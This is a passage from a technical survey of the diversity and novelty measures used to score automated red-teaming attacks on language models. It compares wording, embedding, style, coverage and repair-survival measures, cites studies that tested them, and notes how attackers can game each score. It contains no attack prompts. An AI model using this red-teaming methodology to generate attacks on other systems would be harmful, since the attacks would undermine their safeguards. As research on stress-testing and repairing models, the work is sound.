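| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | Attack style, harm category | The same grid | New style labels from a second judge |
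| *RedTopic* | Topic of the exchange | Topic of the exchange | Retraining, then attacks from outside collections |
| *CoFiBreak* | Embeddings without the subject | Embeddings without the subject | Raw embeddings of attacks on one request |
| ASPIRE, by He and colleagues | New consequences | Consequence, injection method, source | A program confirms each consequence |
| Yun and colleagues | Success against repaired targets | Success against targets retrained on a rival's attacks | Repairs that carry over to larger models |
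| Tava | None | Embeddings | Tactic labels from the same encoder |

When a search maximizes a measure, a high score on that measure mainly confirms that the search worked. A second judge only partly solves this problem. The second judge in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* chose from the same list of styles as the first. The researchers acknowledge that another list could change the scores, and leave that test to future work.

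A milder version of the objection applies to Yun and colleagues' evidence, because they trained and tested their attacker against retrained targets and used the same judge for both. But developers want to find failures that survive a repair, whereas unusual wording is of no interest in itself.

The circular scores remain in use partly because of convention. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 minus Self-BLEU as its main diversity score to match earlier red-teaming work, and supplements it with two embedding distances.

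Scores can also disagree when the search rewarded none of them, as in Tava's three runs. Near-duplicates are attacks on the same request with a similarity above 0.95, and evenness is the normalized entropy of the tactics among successful attacks:

| Run | Embedding spread kept | Near-duplicates | Evenness of tactics, last four updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 21% | 0.29 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 19% | Between 0.47 and 0.65 |
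| 3 | 0.62 | 13% | Between 0.60 and 0.71 |

The first run is the narrowest by a wide margin only on the evenness score. Testers who use the same encoder can therefore still disagree about which attacker collapsed if they use different scores.

### Which measures predict the number of faults

A fairer comparison would count causes of failure by one method and then test which measures predict that count. The closest study to this, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021), is about image classifiers. It paired five small networks with four sets of images in six combinations. The images showed handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers, and everyday objects and animals.

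They began by comparing each measure with the number of images that a network got wrong, and found no significant relationship. They suspected that many errors had the same cause, so they estimated the number of faults instead:

1. They collected every image that the network misclassified.
2. They described each image with 512 numbers, called features, from VGG-16, a separate network trained on millions of photographs. They added the correct label and the network's wrong answer.
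3. They compressed these descriptions and ran a clustering program that looks for dense groups. Each group counted as one fault, and they discarded errors that belonged to no group.

This gave between 85 and 187 faults per combination. To check the groups, the researchers carried out a version of the repair test on the ten largest groups for each of two networks. They retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of one group, then tested it on the rest of that group and on the other groups. These are the shares of former errors that the retrained networks got right:

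| Network | Same group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 67% | 28% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |

The groups are therefore related to the causes of the errors. The figure for other groups was nearly the same whichever group was repaired, which suggests that much of it came from retraining itself. A control network retrained without any of the errors would have settled this.

The measure that did best was geometric diversity. If each row of a matrix *V* holds the features of one input in a set *S*, then

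$$G(S) = \det\left(V V^{\top}\right)$$

This score is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the feature vectors. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of *c*, it equals 1 − *c*². Identical inputs score 0, inputs with a similarity of 0.6 score 0.64, and inputs whose vectors are at right angles score 1. Adding an equal blend of two inputs already in the set reduces the score to 0, because the blend's vector lies in the same plane as theirs and the box becomes flat. Adding an exact duplicate also reduces the score to 0, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues removed duplicates first.

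Geometric diversity is closely related to the elliptical bonus. Adding the identity matrix inside the determinant stops duplicates from reducing the score to 0. Each new input then multiplies the score by 1 + *b*², where *b* is the input's elliptical bonus.

For each of the six combinations, the researchers drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of faults in a set. The table shows how often the correlation was positive and statistically significant:

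| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| Share of each neuron's usual range covered | 5 |
| Share of neurons that are ever among the most active in their layer | 4 |
| Surprise relative to the training data (two versions) | 3 and 0 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Activations outside the usual range (two versions) | 2 and 2 |

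The seven coverage measures had 18 such results in 210 tests, when chance alone would produce about five. Neuron coverage therefore didn't reliably track faults. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that errors raise coverage hardly more than harmless noise does.

Geometric diversity had consistent but weak correlations. They ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 in four of the six combinations, so in those four it accounted for at most 15% of the variation in the ranking of the sets.

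The comparison also favours geometric diversity because that measure and the fault groups both use VGG-16 features, while the coverage measures use the activations of the network under test. A set of images with widely spread VGG-16 features could cover more fault groups simply because the groups were defined with the same features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for a related problem by clustering all the test images, including those the network classified correctly. The number of these clusters in a set didn't predict the number of faults, and they take this as evidence against a confounding factor. But this doesn't separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the features it uses. A stronger check would compute geometric diversity from another network's features and see whether the correlations hold.

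Shared features can't be the whole explanation, since the standard deviation used them too and succeeded in only ten settings. But they make the gap between geometric diversity and neuron coverage hard to interpret.

This result also may not hold for a novelty bonus, because the sets were sampled at random rather than selected for a high score. A measure that predicts faults in random sets can stop doing so once an attacker learns to raise it.

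### The nearest test on language models

No equivalent comparison seems to exist for language models. The nearest is *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, in which Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tested 46 prompt templates (fixed instructions with slots for varying inputs) on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their method repeatedly picks the input farthest from those already tested. They scored several distance measures from 0 to 100 by how early the failures turned up, with a random order scoring about 50.

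A distance based on compression, which treats two texts as similar if they shrink well together, beat random order by 7% on average. A related method that compresses whole sets of texts did about as well. Distances based on two-unit sequences and on sentence embeddings gave no significant improvement. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Compression | Sentence embeddings | Random order |
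|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 82.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Counting objects | 60.3 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Sorting descriptions into categories | 51.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |

Aghababaeyan and colleagues dropped a compression measure from their study because it barely changed when they went from one kind of image in a set to ten. So the distance measure that works best for one kind of input can be useless for another.

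Yoon and colleagues also counted failures rather than causes. In two of their examples, the model mistook a description of a company for a description of a building. One change to the prompt would probably fix both, but they count as two failures. The researchers consider such repetition useful because it helps a developer spot a pattern. They improved their results slightly by measuring distance only from inputs the model had handled correctly. This let the search stay close to known failures, even though a novelty bonus is supposed to push it away from them.

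### Difference relative to what

In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that no measure of diversity is neutral. A model can use a large vocabulary and still convey the same meaning every time, so whether its texts are diverse depends on what the reader cares about. Rios-Sialer therefore asks the people affected to name the properties that matter, which the paper calls structures, and to say how to score them. The norm is the average score across a model's outputs, and each output departs from it by some amount.

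The paper's example is social bias. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, wrote love stories about a nurse, it usually made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse a man, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. Someone who scored only the plots would have missed both patterns.

The same calculation works for the example failures. If an archive contains failures 1 to 4 and topic is the only structure, the archive's average is one quarter topic Y. Failure 3 differs from that average by 0.75 and the others by 0.25, so failure 3 is the most unusual. If language is the only structure, failure 4 is the most unusual by the same margin.

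Safety testers can accept the argument without concluding that every choice of structure is equally good. The number of mechanisms depends on the repair the developer has in mind, and choosing a repair is a choice of context in Rios-Sialer's sense. But once the developer has chosen, testers can observe whether the repair for failure 1 also stops failure 3. A tester who picked topic as the structure would turn out to be wrong. No comparable experiment could decide whether love stories should be compared by gender or by plot.

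A harder problem is that people can only name structures they have thought of. Rios-Sialer makes this point about marginalized groups, whose traces in the data are so faint that "we do not know what to look for". The same applies to an unknown weakness in a target, and asking more people for their lists may not uncover it.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Access needed | Typical false split | Typical false merge | How an attacker can game it | Strongest evidence that it tracks causes |
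|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Attack texts | A paraphrase | A one-word change that makes a harmless request dangerous | Synonyms, padding, translation | None; it detects literal repetition |
| Meaning (embeddings) | Attack texts, an encoder | The same trick on a new subject | Two tricks applied to one request | An irrelevant paragraph | Better repairs with DiveR-CT's attacks, though other changes may explain them |
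| Attack style and harm category | Texts, a judge, two lists | One style in several harm categories | A new tactic under the nearest heading | One trick reworded to fit many cells | Weak; Shihab and Afrin found no benefit for repairs |
| Target's behaviour | Responses or tool logs | One defect with several harms | Two defects with the same harm | An old answer in a new format | Better repairs with RedTopic's attacks, with the same caveat |
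| Activation distance | The target's internals | A new subject or language | Two causes that look alike in the layer measured | Padding that shifts the average | None that isolates the distance |
| Coverage of internal units | The target's internals | An odd but harmless format | A new cause that uses units already covered | Extreme or strange inputs | None; rarely related to faults in images |
| Visit counts | Whatever the counted features require | Depends on the features | Depends on the features | Endless unique texts, if it counts whole texts | None in red teaming |
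| Prediction error | Whatever the predictor's inputs require | Depends on the features | A second weakness in familiar material | Endless strange inputs | None in red teaming; some gains in mathematics |
| Survival after repair | The ability to retrain the target | A rewording that a shallow repair missed | Several weaknesses that one repair removed | Rewordings, and errors by the judge | Yun and colleagues' cross-attacks, which succeeded 24% to 31% of the time one way and under 1% the other |

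Geometric diversity has no row of its own because it is a way of summarizing features, which could be embeddings or activations. Only Aghababaeyan and colleagues have checked it against estimated faults, and they used images.

### Combining several bonuses

Since each measure makes different mistakes, an obvious response is to add several together. How much this helps depends on how far the measures overlap. Suppose a tester averages *k* scores on a common scale. Each has a correlation of *r* with the true novelty of a failure's cause, and any two have a correlation of *ρ* with each other. The average then has a correlation with the truth of

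$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

If *r* is 0.3 and *ρ* is 0.9, two scores together reach only 0.31, and so do ten. Two scores unrelated to each other would reach 0.42.

Many text measures overlap. According to *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, all the scores in its long list essentially measure repeated n-grams. Measures with different names may also add little. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) examined measures of the shape formed by a text's internal representations. Those that estimate how many dimensions the representations occupy closely followed the variety of the vocabulary, so a tester who added one of them to a wording score could reward varied vocabulary twice. According to the study, text length also distorts such measures.

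A low correlation between two scores isn't enough to justify combining them, because a random number also has a low correlation with everything. If a score has a correlation of 0.3 with the causes of failures, averaging it with noise of equal variance lowers that correlation to 0.21. Testers need to know how strongly each score correlates with the causes, and nobody has measured this for attacks on language models.

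The way the scores are combined matters too. Suppose the archive holds failure 1, and each measure pays 1 for a difference and 0 for a match:

| Bonus | Failure 2 | Failure 3 | Failure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack style | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Topic plus style | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Topic times style | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What the repair test supports | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the style and topic scores rewards a failure when either score wrongly counts it as new. Failure 3 then scores as high as failure 4, even though the repair for failure 1 already fixes failure 3. Multiplying the scores gives no reward when either one wrongly counts a failure as a repeat, so failure 4 scores zero. In this example, the style score works better alone than when it is added to or multiplied by the topic score.

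Some searches keep their objectives separate. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) gives each test one score for the quality of the response and another for the input's distance from the nearest failure in the archive. Such a search can avoid choosing weights by keeping every input that no other input beats on all scores at once. But this filter weakens quickly as scores are added. Among 100 inputs with unrelated scores, it keeps about 5 when there are two scores and about 14 when there are three.
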